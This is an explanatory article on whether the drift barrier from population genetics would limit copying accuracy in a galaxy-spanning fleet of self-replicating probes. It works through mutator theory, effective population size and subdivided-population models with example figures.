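# Copying errors in self-replicating space probes: does the drift barrier apply to a population spread across the stars?

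## What is the question about copying errors in probes?

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that flies to another star, mines material there and builds copies of itself, which leave for other stars and do the same. Nobody has built one. The idea interests astronomers because the probes could multiply so quickly. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) collects estimates that a handful of probes could fill the Galaxy in 4 million to 300 million years. The Galaxy is billions of years old, so if other civilisations had ever launched such probes, some should have arrived here. Their apparent absence is one version of the Fermi paradox, the mismatch between how easily intelligent life could have spread and the lack of any sign that it has.

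Models of this expansion usually leave out copying errors. Nicholson and Forgan (2013), in *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales*, simulated a spreading fleet assuming that every new probe is an exact copy of its parent. Real copying has some error rate. In living things, natural selection holds that rate down, but only to a level that depends on population size, which biologists call the drift barrier. The question is whether a vast fleet of probes scattered over interstellar distances would face a similar barrier, and whether its builders could set the initial error rate so far below the barrier that selection would play no part in keeping it there.

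Robert Freitas made the first quantitative engineering study of a complete probe in 1979 and 1980. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), he took Project Daedalus, an existing design for an interstellar craft that could not replicate, and added everything it would need to copy itself. A 443-ton "seed" grows into a factory at the destination, and the factory builds new probes of 107,000 tons each, not counting fuel. The seed's equipment includes inspection robots and a central computer that keeps the machine's description of itself in six redundant stores, which helps protect the instructions from corruption.

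### The blueprint, and how an error in it becomes heritable

That stored description is the probe's blueprint. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of such machines in the late 1940s, without applying it to spacecraft. Taylor and Dorin describe his scheme in *From Idea to Reality*. A building unit reads an information tape and constructs whatever machine the tape describes, a copying unit duplicates the tape, and a control unit coordinates the two. When the tape describes the whole machine, the machine reproduces itself. It uses the tape both as instructions to follow and as a string of symbols to copy without interpreting them. The tape therefore doesn't need to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another description, and so on for ever.

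Suppose a probe with a sound blueprint builds a daughter. The building unit works from that blueprint, so the daughter's hardware comes out right. The copying unit then gets one digit wrong in the daughter's blueprint, and no check catches it. The daughter works normally, but when it builds a probe, its building unit follows the wrong digit and the granddaughter comes out altered. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* illustrate the same one-generation delay. Because the copying unit does not interpret what it copies, it reproduces the wrong digit as reliably as the right ones. Every later descendant inherits the error unless a second error happens to reverse it or a comparison with an independent record exposes it.

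Von Neumann required his machines to have "the ability to undergo inheritable mutations" because he hoped they would evolve to solve harder problems. A builder of probes would presumably want to prevent such mutations.

Some changed digits make no difference, a few might help, and many would do harm. The harmful error rate, U, is the expected number of new, heritable, harmful errors in one copy of a whole blueprint. A copying generation is one act of a probe building another, including its blueprint.

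Imperfect manufacture is a separate problem from errors in the stored plans. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, considers machines that cut, weld and weigh imperfectly, so that each generation is built slightly worse than the last. In his toy model each generation loses 5% of its function, and replication stops when 10% is left. This takes 45 generations, or about 225 light-years of travel if stars are 5 light-years apart. He stresses that this can happen without a single bit of the plans changing. He also grants that good enough workmanship avoids the collapse, as it does in cells, where errors in the protein-making machinery normally settle at a stable level. He expects collapse anyway for economic reasons, because builders with finite lifespans would want fast replication nearby and would not pay for precision that brings benefits only thousands of years later.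 Faulty manufacture leaves a correct standard to build to, but the drift barrier concerns errors in the plans, which change the standard itself.

### How mutation entered the debate

The worry is about as old as the proposal. Freitas and Merkle credit the computer scientist Michael Arbib with the first suggestion in the scientific literature, in 1974, that self-reproducing machines might serve for interstellar contact, and the passage they quote from him includes the question "What if they start to mutate?" (Self-reproducing spacecraft as such go back further: Taylor and Dorin, in *More Recent Developments*, trace them to J. D. Bernal, forty-five years before Arbib.)

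The physicist Frank Tipler made the idea famous in 1980 by arguing that, since no probes are here, no other civilisation exists. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) quotes his argument that the builders need pay only for the first few probes, and the rest follow "with no further expense to the original species". According to Wiley, Tipler conceded that mutation was a danger, but replied that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight and could build in restrictions so deep that a mutated copy would never function.

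Tipler published a short version of his argument in Physics Today in 1981, and the magazine printed letters in reply in March 1982 under the title *Extraterrestrial intelligence*. In one of them, Gregory Benford of the University of California, Irvine, objected that such machines "will mutate, just as life does", because no template guarantees a faithful copy and cosmic rays would keep altering the instructions. He expected a prudent society to keep its probes within a few hundred parsecs of home, if it launched any.

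The best-known statement of the warning came a year later, in Carl Sagan and William Newman's reply to Tipler. Accounts of their reasoning differ. According to Wiley, they feared that a mutation might turn the probes against their makers or remove the limits on their reproduction, and so thought no wise civilisation would build them. An earlier post on Centauri Dreams attributes their objection to unchecked, "viral-like" spread and does not mention mutation. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, cites them for a runaway to some 10⁴⁷ probes within 150 generations. The accounts are broadly compatible, because perfect copies could multiply like that if their instructions set no limit, and mutation could disable the limit in probes that began with one. Later writers added mutants that eat other probes, the subject of *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial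 Self-Replicating Probes* (2022).

Wiley answers Sagan and Newman partly by comparing probe replication with cell division. A mission to the whole Galaxy needs about 100 billion replications, roughly one per star, while a human body goes through some 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, often without developing cancer. By that comparison, a galactic fleet faces about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk, even before allowing for good engineering. Nicholson and Forgan agree that mutation is not enough to stop every civilisation from building probes, but they reject the comparison because one probe would contain many parts that each correspond to a cell, along with complex software. The comparison also neglects how long errors can persist. Nearly all of a body's cell lineages end when the body dies, along with their errors, but a fleet's lineages have no such end, so an early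 error can still be in circulation ten thousand generations later.

The defence of probes has changed little since Tipler. Ellery holds that layers of error-detecting and error-correcting code, with a cap on the number of generations, can prevent mutation. This may well be true of the first probes built. But the code, the comparison routine and the generation counter are themselves part of the blueprint, so copying errors can alter them too. How the error rate then changes depends on the population, but neither Wiley's summary of the dispute nor Nicholson and Forgan's mentions effective population size.

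### Selection, drift and mutators

Selection is the systematic part of evolutionary change, and drift is the part due to chance. A variant that changes a probe's rate of leaving descendants by 1% has a selection coefficient, s, of 0.01, and tends to spread or dwindle accordingly. Drift occurs when, for example, a rock destroys one probe before it has copied itself and misses another, for reasons unrelated to their blueprints. In a large population, such accidents average out.

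In a small population, luck can outweigh a slight advantage or disadvantage. Suppose one individual in a population of 100 carries a new variant that raises its rate of leaving descendants by 0.1%. A variant with no effect would have a 1% chance of spreading to everyone, because one of the 100 lineages eventually supplies all the descendants and each is equally likely to be that one. The standard formula of population genetics gives the helpful variant a chance of about 1.1% and an equally strong harmful variant about 0.9%, so the outcome depends almost entirely on luck. In a population of 100,000, the same helpful variant has a 0.2% chance, which is 200 times that of a variant with no effect, and the harmful variant has practically none.

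The strength of drift depends on more than the number of probes. The census size, N, is the number of probes that exist and can replicate. The effective population size, Ne, is the size of an ideal, well-mixed population in which drift would be as strong as in the real one. Ne can fall far below N if a few probes leave most of the descendants, or if a billion probes descend from a few founders in each place.

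A mutator is a heritable variant that raises the copying-error rate, and an antimutator lowers it. In a probe, a mutator might be a changed digit in the routine that compares a finished blueprint with the original. It need not harm the probe that carries it, but it harms later descendants, which pick up more errors than their neighbours. The mutator's disadvantage is therefore at most about as large as the increase in U it causes. When U is already tiny, doubling it causes almost no disadvantage. This creates the drift barrier, the error rate below which a further reduction brings too small an advantage for selection to favour it over drift. Very roughly, the barrier lies where U is 1/Ne.

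### An example fleet

Numbers help here, and nobody has real ones. The values below are assumptions, chosen to be easy to work with.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Settled star systems | 10⁶ |
| Replicating probes in each system | 10³ |
| Census size, N | 10⁹ |
| Functional bits in one blueprint | 10¹⁰ (about 1.25 gigabytes) |
| Selection coefficient of a typical harmful error, s | 0.01 |
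| Copying generations from the origin to the farthest system | 10⁴ |
| Designed error rate, U | 10⁻¹⁵ |

The designed error rate is the rate of harmful copying errors in the first probes, set by the builders' codes and checks. If every error in a functional bit were harmful, a rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per blueprint would mean 10⁻²⁵ per bit.

The figure of 10⁴ generations is on the high side. If a million systems filled a ball around the origin, the farthest would be only about sixty steps away, moving from neighbour to neighbour, so 10⁴ generations would allow more than 150 rounds of copying in each system before the next departure. It is safer to overestimate the number of generations than to underestimate it, because more generations give errors more chances to build up.

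Building the whole fleet takes about a billion copies and, at the designed error rate, produces on average a millionth of one harmful error. If the rate stayed at that level, mutation would never be a problem for this fleet.

### Two questions and three claims

Whether selection would help keep the copying error rate at its designed level depends on two questions. Is the effective population size of a scattered fleet large enough for selection to keep copying accurate? And is the designed error rate so low that selection could not maintain it regardless?

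As a first estimate, suppose the fleet is perfectly mixed, so that its effective population size, Ne, equals its actual size, N. Drift then overwhelms selection on fitness differences smaller than about one part in 10⁹. A mutator that doubles the designed error rate lowers its descendants' fitness by about one part in 10¹⁵, which is a million times too small for selection to act on.

Effective population size (Ne) still matters because it sets the error rate at which selection would begin to resist if the rate did creep upwards. With an Ne of 10⁹, that threshold is near one harmful error in a billion copies, and at that rate a lineage of 10⁴ generations would almost certainly reach the farthest system without one. With an Ne of 1,000, the threshold is near one in a thousand, and the same lineage would pick up about ten harmful errors, before subtracting any that selection removed.

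Three claims about a very low error rate are easy to confuse. The first, a claim about physics and engineering, is that the rate is impossible to reach. Benford's remark about templates is of this kind, as is another letter in the same issue of Physics Today, in which Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj argued that an infallible system would need infinite energy. Both arguments are against an error rate of exactly zero, not against a rate of 10⁻¹⁵.

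Another claim is that selection cannot produce an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵. A population that started with inaccurate copying would evolve towards greater accuracy and stall at the barrier. This may explain why organisms copy no better than they do, but it does not limit engineers, who do not have to reach 10⁻¹⁵ by small steps that each increase the number of descendants. Tipler's point about foresight is a good answer to this claim.

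The remaining claim is that selection cannot maintain the error rate, because mutators that arise below the barrier do too little harm for selection to remove them. Foresight in the original design does not answer this claim, because the problem begins after launch.

The drift barrier limits how low an error rate selection can produce or maintain, but not how low a rate engineers can achieve. An error rate too low for selection to maintain may still persist, because mutators, probes that copy less accurately, must first arise. When copying is this accurate, the errors that create them would be extremely rare.

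## How does drift set a floor on copying error?

A mutator doesn't necessarily harm the probe that carries it, so selection can act on it only through the extra errors its descendants pick up. Finding the drift barrier means working out how much those errors reduce the fitness of the mutator's lineage and comparing that reduction with the strength of drift.

The biologist Michael Lynch argued in *The cellular, developmental and population-genetic determinants of mutation-rate evolution* (2008), and again in *Evolution of the mutation rate*, that mutation rates can stop falling even if greater accuracy has no drawbacks. An antimutator that prevents only very rare errors has so small an advantage that selection cannot spread it through a finite population. A common belief had been that mutation rates stop falling because, beyond some point, the drawbacks of better copying outweigh its benefits.

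### What a mutator costs its lineage

Call the number of extra harmful errors that a mutator causes per copy ΔU. In a clonal population, where each daughter takes its whole blueprint from one parent, these errors stay in the same lineage as the mutator until their carriers die out. Lynch (2012), in *The Population-genetic Environment*, a set of lecture slides, works out the cost. Each copying generation adds ΔU extra errors to the average member of the mutator's lineage. Selection removes errors at a rate s, because carriers leave a fraction s fewer descendants. Gains and losses balance when the average member carries ΔU/s extra errors, and since each of them costs s, the total disadvantage is

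(ΔU / s) × s = ΔU.

A mutator's eventual disadvantage does not depend on how harmful each error is. Suppose a mutator adds one harmful error per thousand copies. If each error lowers fitness by 1%, the average member ends up with a tenth of an extra error, and the lineage's fitness is 0.1% lower. If each error lowers fitness by only 0.1%, selection takes ten times as long to remove it, so the average member carries one extra error and the lineage's fitness is again 0.1% lower. This disadvantage takes on the order of 1/s generations to develop, where s is the fraction of fitness lost per error, because a new mutator starts with no extra errors. When s is 0.01, that is about a hundred generations.

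### Whole blueprints and exchanged parts

Sexual reproduction weakens selection against mutators, because it separates them from the errors they cause. Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues, in *Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate*, give a general formula. With s written as a positive number, it reads

disadvantage ≈ ΔU × s × t, where t ≈ 1/(r + s − rs).

Here t is the average number of generations a new error stays with the mutator, and r is the chance per generation that an exchange of genetic material separates them. Without exchange, r is zero, t is 1/s, and the disadvantage is ΔU, as before. With free recombination, offspring inherit the mutator and the error independently, so r is one half and t is about two generations. The disadvantage then falls to about 2sΔU, because lineages that no longer carry the mutator suffer most of the harm.

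The difference can be about a thousandfold. *Dynamics of mutators of arbitrary dominance in humans* (Saeidi, Sella and colleagues, 2026) assumes that about 8% of new human mutations are harmful and that each lowers fitness by 0.05%. By the paper's formula, a variant that makes a parent pass on three extra mutations has a disadvantage of about 0.02%. In a clonal species with the same values, the disadvantage would be 24%.

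A von Neumann probe is clonal because its copying unit duplicates one parent's tape from end to end. A faulty checking routine is therefore inherited together with every error it misses. Redundant copies on board don't change this, since they all come from the same parent. Builders might, however, let neighbouring probes swap sections of their blueprints, perhaps to spread improvements. (Comparing blueprints to correct them is different, because that lowers U.) If s is 0.01 and swapping separates a faulty routine from a given error once in a thousand generations, the routine's disadvantage would fall by only 9%. Separation once in a hundred generations would halve the disadvantage. Completely free exchange would leave about 2% of it and raise the drift barrier to about fifty times its clonal level.

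Lafond and colleagues found much the same in simulations of organisms with two copies of each gene, where a harmful error reduced fitness by 7%. An antimutator took over a clonal population 6.4 times as often as it did a fully sexual one, roughly as the formula predicts. When the organisms had sex only once in a hundred generations, its chance of taking over was indistinguishable from that in a clonal population. So occasional swapping between probes would make little difference.

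Clonal copying also passes on each blueprint as a unit, so selection cannot sort its good digits from its bad ones. As Lafond and colleagues point out, the resulting interference lowers Ne. In organisms that carry many harmful mutations, this could offset the stronger selection against mutators. It would hardly matter in a fleet with very accurate copying, because so few probes would carry a harmful error. If U is 10⁻⁹ and s is 0.01, only about one probe in ten million does.

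### Where drift takes over

The textbook chapter *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* (2022) describes variants whose effects are much smaller than 1/Ne as "essentially invisible to the eyes of natural selection". The standard formula for a variant's chance of taking over a population shows how quickly selection weakens around 1/Ne. The table gives this chance for a mutator and an antimutator, relative to a variant with no effect, whose chance is set to 1.

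| Size of the mutator's disadvantage, or the antimutator's advantage | Mutator's relative chance | Antimutator's relative chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10/Ne | 0.00000004 | 20 |
| 1/Ne | 0.31 | 2.3 |
| 0.1/Ne | 0.90 | 1.1 |

At 10/Ne, a mutator practically never takes over. At 0.1/Ne, it does so nearly as often as a variant with no effect.

The drift barrier follows by setting the disadvantage equal to 1/Ne. A mutator that doubles the error rate adds U errors per copy, so ΔU equals U. In a clonal population, selection therefore loses its grip on doublings when U falls to about 1/Ne. With free recombination the condition is 2sU ≈ 1/Ne, which puts the barrier at about 1/(2sNe). (For organisms with two copies of each gene the threshold is 1/(2Ne), but a probe has one blueprint.)

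### How an accurate copier takes over

This derivation treats ΔU as an ordinary disadvantage, which is a good approximation only while most blueprints are free of harmful errors. James and Jain (2015), in *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates*, also covered the case where most blueprints carry them. They calculated the chance that one accurate copier takes over a large clonal population of less accurate ones, mostly neglecting the accurate copier's own errors because it makes so few. In their model, each harmful error multiplies fitness by 1 − s, and the population has reached a balance between new errors and selection, in which the average member carries U/s errors.

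If U is far below s, nearly every member of the population is free of errors. A new accurate copier therefore almost certainly starts without errors, and its advantage over the rest is U. Most new variants, even useful ones, die out by chance while they are still rare. In a large population, a variant with a small advantage takes over with a probability of about twice that advantage, so the accurate copier's chance is about 2U.

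If U is far above s, every member carries many errors. Take an s of 0.0001 and a U of 0.01. The average member then carries 100 errors, with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose the accurate copier arises in a member that has 105. Its descendants keep all 105, because nothing in a clonal lineage removes them, and so they remain worse than the average of the population however well they copy. If it arises in a member with 90, it starts ten errors ahead, which is worth 0.1%, and accurate copying preserves that lead. The outcome depends mainly on how far below the average a lucky member starts. That distance is typically about √(U/s) errors, each worth s, which multiplies out to √(sU). James and Jain's full result is

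√(2sU/π),

or about 0.0008 in this example. The simpler rule of 2U would have given 0.02.

Selection stops favouring accuracy when the accurate copier's chance of taking over falls to 1/N, the chance for a variant with no effect. N here is the size of an ideal population, so it corresponds to Ne in a real one. Setting 2U equal to 1/N gives a floor of about 1/N, which is consistent with U being far below s only if Ns is much larger than 1. When Ns is much smaller than 1, setting √(sU) equal to 1/N gives a floor of about 1/(sN²). In a population of 1,000 with an s of 0.0001, Ns is 0.1 and the floor is 0.01, ten times higher than 1/N. In small populations with mild errors, accuracy therefore stops improving at a higher error rate, because the quality of the blueprint a copier happens to start with matters more than the benefit of copying it well.

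The 1/(sN²) law is less secure than the 1/N law. It assumes the spread of errors found in an infinite population, and drift disturbs that spread most when Ns is small, because the members with the fewest errors can die out by chance without being replaced. James and Jain say their argument for extending the result to finite populations is not a rigorous proof. The floor followed both laws in their simulations of finite populations, where s was 0.0064 and accurate copiers made half as many errors as the rest, but they describe those results as preliminary.

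For the example fleet, where s is 0.01, the 1/(sN²) law would matter only if Ne fell below about 100. At an Ne of 10, the law gives a floor of one harmful error per copy.

### Small changes and enormous ones

Few improvements to a copying system eliminate errors entirely. In experiments, evolving microbe populations have often lowered their mutation rates by only a factor of two or three. In *Fixation probability of a nonmutator in a large population of asexual mutators*, Jain and James (2017) therefore extended the calculation to modest improvements. They found that when both error rates are below s, the better copier's chance of taking over is twice the difference between the two rates.

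A variant that changes U by a fraction x therefore gains or loses xU, and drift outweighs this effect once xU is less than about 1/Ne. This happens for a 10% change when U falls to 10/Ne, and for a 1% change when U falls to 100/Ne. A population that could improve its copying only in steps of 1% would stall at an error rate about fifty times higher than one that could halve its error rate in a single step.

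Small improvements do even worse in a population that already carries many errors. In the example with 100 errors per member, a variant that halved the error rate would have to arise in a member with fewer than 50 errors to gain a lasting advantage. Fifty is five standard deviations below the average, so this would almost never happen. Jain and James accordingly found that, for a fixed proportional improvement, the chance of takeover first rises with U and then falls exponentially.

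The condition xU ≈ 1/Ne implies that selection can still remove a mutator if x is large enough. At the designed error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ and an Ne of 10⁹, drift overwhelms selection against a mutator that doubles the rate, or even one that multiplies it by a thousand. But a mutator that multiplied the rate by a hundred million would have a disadvantage of 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the threshold of 10⁻⁹, and selection would remove it. Changes of that size are easy to imagine in a probe, where one wrong digit might switch off an entire check.

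A rate below 1/Ne can thus drift upward only if milder mutators are possible. Saeidi and colleagues similarly point out that, for living species, the drift-barrier hypothesis assumes that some mutators have effects too small for selection to oppose in small populations but not in large ones. If every possible mutator in a probe were catastrophic, selection could hold the error rate far below the usual barrier. But if some mutators raised the rate tenfold, six of them in succession could raise it from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁹, with selection opposing only the last.

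### A balance that keeps moving

The error rate fluctuates around the floor rather than stopping there, because mutators and antimutators keep arising near it and some of each take over by chance. Lafond and colleagues describe the result as a stable equilibrium, in which selection lowers the error rate when it rises too far, and new mutators and drift raise it when it falls too far.

The position of this equilibrium follows from the formula behind the table above. Suppose that changes to the error rate come in steps of a fraction x and that mutators arise b times as often as antimutators. By that formula, an antimutator's chance of taking over is e raised to the power 2NexU times that of a mutator. Steps up and steps down balance when this ratio equals b, which gives

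U ≈ ln b / (2xNe).

If each mutator doubles the error rate and mutators are ten times as common as antimutators, the equilibrium is about 1.2/Ne. Making mutators a thousand times as common raises it only to 3.5/Ne. If each mutator instead raises the rate by 10% and the ratio is still ten, the equilibrium is about 12/Ne. So "about 1/Ne" could easily be off by a factor of ten, and the size of each step affects the equilibrium more than the ratio of mutators to antimutators does.

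The upward pull depends on mutators being more common than antimutators. If b were 1, the logarithm would be zero, and an error rate that started below the barrier would be as likely to step down as up. Lafond and colleagues concede that there is little direct evidence of such a bias in organisms, and researchers have isolated many antimutators. They still think the bias is likely, because there are many ways to break a repair gene but few to improve one, and no single mutation can restore a deleted one. The case for a bias seems stronger for a probe. Its builders would presumably start it with the best checks they could devise, so almost any random change would make those checks worse.

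Lynch's slides include simulated populations that slowly settle at such an equilibrium, at a level inversely proportional to Ne. His plots cover 25 million generations for a population of 10⁵ and 500 million for one of 10⁷.

The slides also bear on the idea of protecting probes with several layers of checks. Lynch modelled a population that adds a second layer of error correction to an existing one. Errors at first become much rarer, but both layers then gradually deteriorate until together they perform no better than the single layer did. This happens because selection acts on the errors that get past all the layers together. Once those are rare enough, a slightly worse version of either layer has almost no effect on fitness. An extra layer would therefore lower a fleet's error rate at first, but it wouldn't lower the error rate at which selection begins to act against further deterioration.

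### The example fleet, if it were well mixed

If every probe in the example fleet competed equally with every other, Ne would be 10⁹. *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* gives estimates of about 10⁴ to 10⁹ for living species, so the fleet would match the highest of these. With an s of 0.01, Ns is 10⁷ and the 1/N law applies. The floor is then about 10⁻⁹ harmful errors per copy, in line with the first estimate. That is 10⁻¹⁹ per bit for 10¹⁰ functional bits, assuming they all matter.

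If every probe made one copy at the floor error rate, the whole fleet would produce about one new harmful error. A mutator that doubled the rate and had spread to a thousand probes would cause about one extra harmful error among them in a million copying generations. Long before that error occurred, ordinary accidents would have determined whether the lineage grew or died out.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ rests on several assumptions:

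- The population has a constant size. A fleet that begins with a handful of probes and grows to a billion spends its early generations with a much smaller Ne.
- The error rate has had time to reach equilibrium. A variant without any effect needs about 2Ne generations to drift through an ideal population of this kind, which is two billion here, and the example fleet has only 10⁴. The floor tells us where the error rate would eventually settle, which may be very different from where it stands when the last system is reached.
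- No errors are beneficial. In a clonal population, a helpful error spreads together with the rest of its blueprint, so a mutator that happens to produce one can spread with it.
- Accuracy is free. If checking a blueprint slowed replication by even a few parts in a billion, selection for speed could outweigh selection for accuracy at this floor.

In the journal version of their paper, James and Jain (2016) acknowledge that they ignored the drawbacks of accuracy, and that recombination and epistasis could also change the relation between population size and error rate. Epistasis means that the harm done by one error depends on which others are present. A probe might well show it, for example if it could tolerate a fault in either of two backup systems but not in both. But when harmful errors are as rare as one in a billion copies, two would seldom occur in the same blueprint.

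For a fleet spread among the stars, the most important assumption is that the population is well mixed. An Ne of 10⁹ requires that any probe's descendants can displace those of any other probe, including one on the far side of the settled region.

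## Can selection act among lineages that hardly compete?

Once every star system is full, a probe's descendants can displace probes in another system only by flying there and competing for a place. If such journeys are rare, the fleet behaves more like a million loosely connected populations of a thousand than like one population of a billion.

### Effective size in a divided population

*The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring* credits the geneticist Sewall Wright with introducing the concept of effective population size in 1931. He also devised the simplest model of a divided population, the island model. It has n local populations of N individuals each. In every generation, a fraction m of each local population consists of newcomers, who are equally likely to come from any of the others. The model ignores distance, which is unrealistic for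 stars, but it makes the effects of division easy to calculate.

When newcomers are rare, probes in the same system become close relatives. A statistic called FST measures how close. It is 0 if two probes from one system are no more alike than two from anywhere in the fleet, and 1 if all the probes in each system carry the same variants. For a large number of clonal populations in the island model,

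FST = 1/(1 + 2Nm) and Ne = nN/(1 − FST).

Here Nm is the number of newcomers per system per generation. Because 1 − FST is less than 1, Ne is larger than the census size, nN. If one newcomer arrives in each system of the example fleet every thousand copying generations, FST is about 0.998 and Ne is about 5 × 10¹¹, five hundred times the number of probes. Nei and Takahata (1993) likewise found in *Effective Population Size, Genetic Diversity, and Coalescence Time in Subdivided Populations* that Ne can be much greater than the actual number of individuals. Drift still eliminates variants within each system, but different systems keep different variants, so the fleet loses them very slowly.

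This increase requires all systems to contribute equally to later generations. Whitlock and Barton (1997), in *The effective size of a subdivided population*, derived a formula without that restriction. For systems of equal size it becomes

Ne = nN / ((1 + V)(1 − FST)),

where V is the variance among systems in their eventual contribution to the whole population, on a scale where the average contribution is 1. If V is zero, this is Wright's result. If only a thousand of the million systems supplied the fleet's long-term descendants, in equal shares, 1 + V would be 1,000 and Ne would be a thousand times smaller. Whitlock and Barton conclude that division usually lowers Ne, contrary to what the island model suggests.

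Local extinction is one reason why contributions differ. Suppose an accident destroys every probe in a system and a single newcomer refills it. One lineage gains a thousand places at once, for reasons unrelated to its blueprint. When migration and extinction are both rare, Ne is approximately

n / (2(m + e)FST),

where e is the chance per generation that a system dies out. With one newcomer per system per generation and no extinction, the example fleet has an Ne of 1.5 × 10⁹. If each system also dies out about once in a hundred generations, and one probe refills it, Ne falls to about 5 × 10⁷.

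Living species have much larger gaps between census size and Ne. Lynch puts the average bacterial species at about 10²¹ individuals, yet no species appears to have an Ne above about 10⁹. He attributes most of the gap to linkage rather than geography. When a helpful mutation spreads, it carries along everything else on the same chromosome, which has the same effect as a brief drop in population. In theory, Ne then only about doubles with each tenfold increase in population. The estimates are rough, and most of the bacterial ones come from pathogens, whose Ne may be unusually low, but a trillionfold gap would still be large even if the estimates were far off.

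Clonal probes have completely linked blueprints, but if copying is very accurate, too few new variants would arise for linkage to lower Ne much. Isolation and resettlement would probably matter more to a fleet than they do to bacteria.

### Why division alone leaves the barrier where it was

Dividing a population weakens selection as well as drift, so an Ne of 5 × 10¹¹ does not put the drift barrier at 2 × 10⁻¹². In a system full of close relatives, an accurate copier competes mostly with other accurate copiers. Cherry and Wakeley (2003), in *A diffusion approximation for selection and drift in a subdivided population*, remark that results in this field give such different impressions of how division affects Ne that no single value seems able to describe a divided population.

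The way out is to adjust the selection coefficient too. Whitlock (2003), in *Fixation probability and time in subdivided populations*, extended the standard theory to many kinds of division. If each system's output doesn't depend on which variants live there, a new variant with a small advantage s takes over the whole population with a probability of about

2s(1 − FST)Ne/(nN).

In the island model Ne is nN/(1 − FST), so everything except 2s cancels. That is the chance in a well-mixed population.

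In *The probability of fixation of a favoured allele in a subdivided population*, Barton (1993) credits this result to Maruyama (1970). It holds if the local populations are stable and migration is symmetrical, so that moving probes between systems does not change how much each system contributes. Barton splits a takeover into two stages, which also helps show why dividing the population makes no difference when newcomers are rare.

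A new variant must first take over its own system. With S standing for 2Ns, and exp(x) for e raised to the power x, the chance of this is

(1 − exp(−2s)) / (1 − exp(−S)).

The variant must then spread from system to system. A carrier that arrives in a system without the variant is exp(S) times as likely to take it over as a non-carrier that arrives in a system full of carriers. Starting with one system out of n and gaining or losing systems at those odds, the variant ends up with all of them with a probability of

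(1 − exp(−S)) / (1 − exp(−nS)).

Multiplying the two gives (1 − exp(−2s)) / (1 − exp(−2nNs)), which is the formula for a single well-mixed population of nN individuals.

In the example fleet, an antimutator might have an advantage of 10⁻⁸, ten times the barrier for a well-mixed fleet. It would take over its own system one time in a thousand, no more often than a variant with no effect. Its odds in each exchange between systems would be only 1.00002 to 1. But across a million systems, that slight bias would make it 20 times as likely to take over the fleet as a variant with no effect. The barrier therefore stays near 10⁻⁹ however rare newcomers are, as long as they keep arriving and time is unlimited.

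### When systems die out and others refill them

Maruyama's result fails if the probe populations of whole systems die out. Barton analysed local populations that die out at random and refill immediately. If a single individual founds each new population, the system fills with copies of one probe, whatever the quality of its blueprint. Variants gain and lose systems this way by chance. Selection can act only when newcomers arrive in occupied systems and compete with the residents, so its effect depends mostly on how often populations die out compared with how often newcomers arrive.

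For variants with very small effects, which include most mutators near the barrier, extinction multiplies the chance of takeover by

2M / ((Λ + 2)(Λ + M)).

In the example fleet, M is twice the number of newcomers per system per generation, and Λ is 2,000 times the chance per generation that a system dies out. The drift barrier is 10⁻⁹ divided by this factor.

| Newcomers arriving in each system | Each system dies out | Drift barrier (harmful errors per copy) |
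|---|---|---|
| Any steady rate | Never | 10⁻⁹ |
| One per generation | Once in 10,000 generations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| One per generation | Once in 1,000 generations | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| One per 1,000 generations | Once in 10,000 generations | 10⁻⁷ |
| One per 1,000 generations | Once in 1,000 generations | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

The fleet in the last row has an Ne of about 5 × 10⁸, which on its own would suggest a barrier of 2 × 10⁻⁹. The actual barrier is a thousand times higher because newcomers so rarely give selection anything to act on. Barton concludes more generally that the behaviour of variants with no effect does not reveal how a population's structure affects selection. *Selection in a Subdivided Population With Local Extinction and Recolonization* reaches the compatible conclusion that extinction and resettlement make harmful variants more likely to take over and helpful ones less likely.

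The effect of extinction depends greatly on how many founders resettle a system. If the system receives as many founders as it has places, and they arrive independently from many systems, extinction can never reduce a helpful variant's chance by more than half. Founders with different blueprints compete while the system refills, so selection can act then too. The barrier for the example fleet would stay below about 2 × 10⁻⁹ in this case, even if systems died out often. Resettlement by a handful of probes from two or three neighbours would fall between the extremes.

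Extinction also weakens small advantages more than large ones. When a single probe founds each system and few newcomers arrive, a variant's chance of taking over is proportional, over some range, to the square of its advantage, so a tenfold smaller advantage means a hundredfold smaller chance. This range begins where selection is stronger than drift within a single system, which for a system of a thousand probes means an advantage well above 0.05%.

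### Systems with no contact at all

If no probe ever moved between settled systems, each system would be a separate population with an Ne of at most 1,000. Selection could then lower the error rate only to about 10⁻³ harmful errors per copy, a million times the rate in a well-mixed fleet.

The formulas in *The role of migration in mutant dynamics in fragmented populations* show what happens to harmful variants in such a fleet. In the long run, some isolated populations consist entirely of carriers. Suppose an error lowers fitness by 0.1% and copying reverses it as often as it creates it. About 27% of isolated systems with a thousand probes would eventually contain nothing but carriers. For an error that lowers fitness by 1%, the figure is only 0.004%. For a mutator with a negligible disadvantage, only the supply of new variants matters: if mutators arise ten times as often as antimutators,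 they would end up holding 91% of the systems. (These are equilibrium figures, and a fleet that copies accurately would take an extremely long time to approach them.)

A little migration may not restore the well-mixed outcome. In the same paper's model, harmful variants stay unusually common if the local populations are below a critical size and migration is rare enough, and the change in Ne does not explain the excess. In the paper's experiment with mouse cells growing in 96 wells, moving cells between wells changed the distribution of labelled cells as theory predicts. The label was meant not to affect growth, so the experiment supports the model's treatment of drift and migration but doesn't test its prediction about harmful variants.

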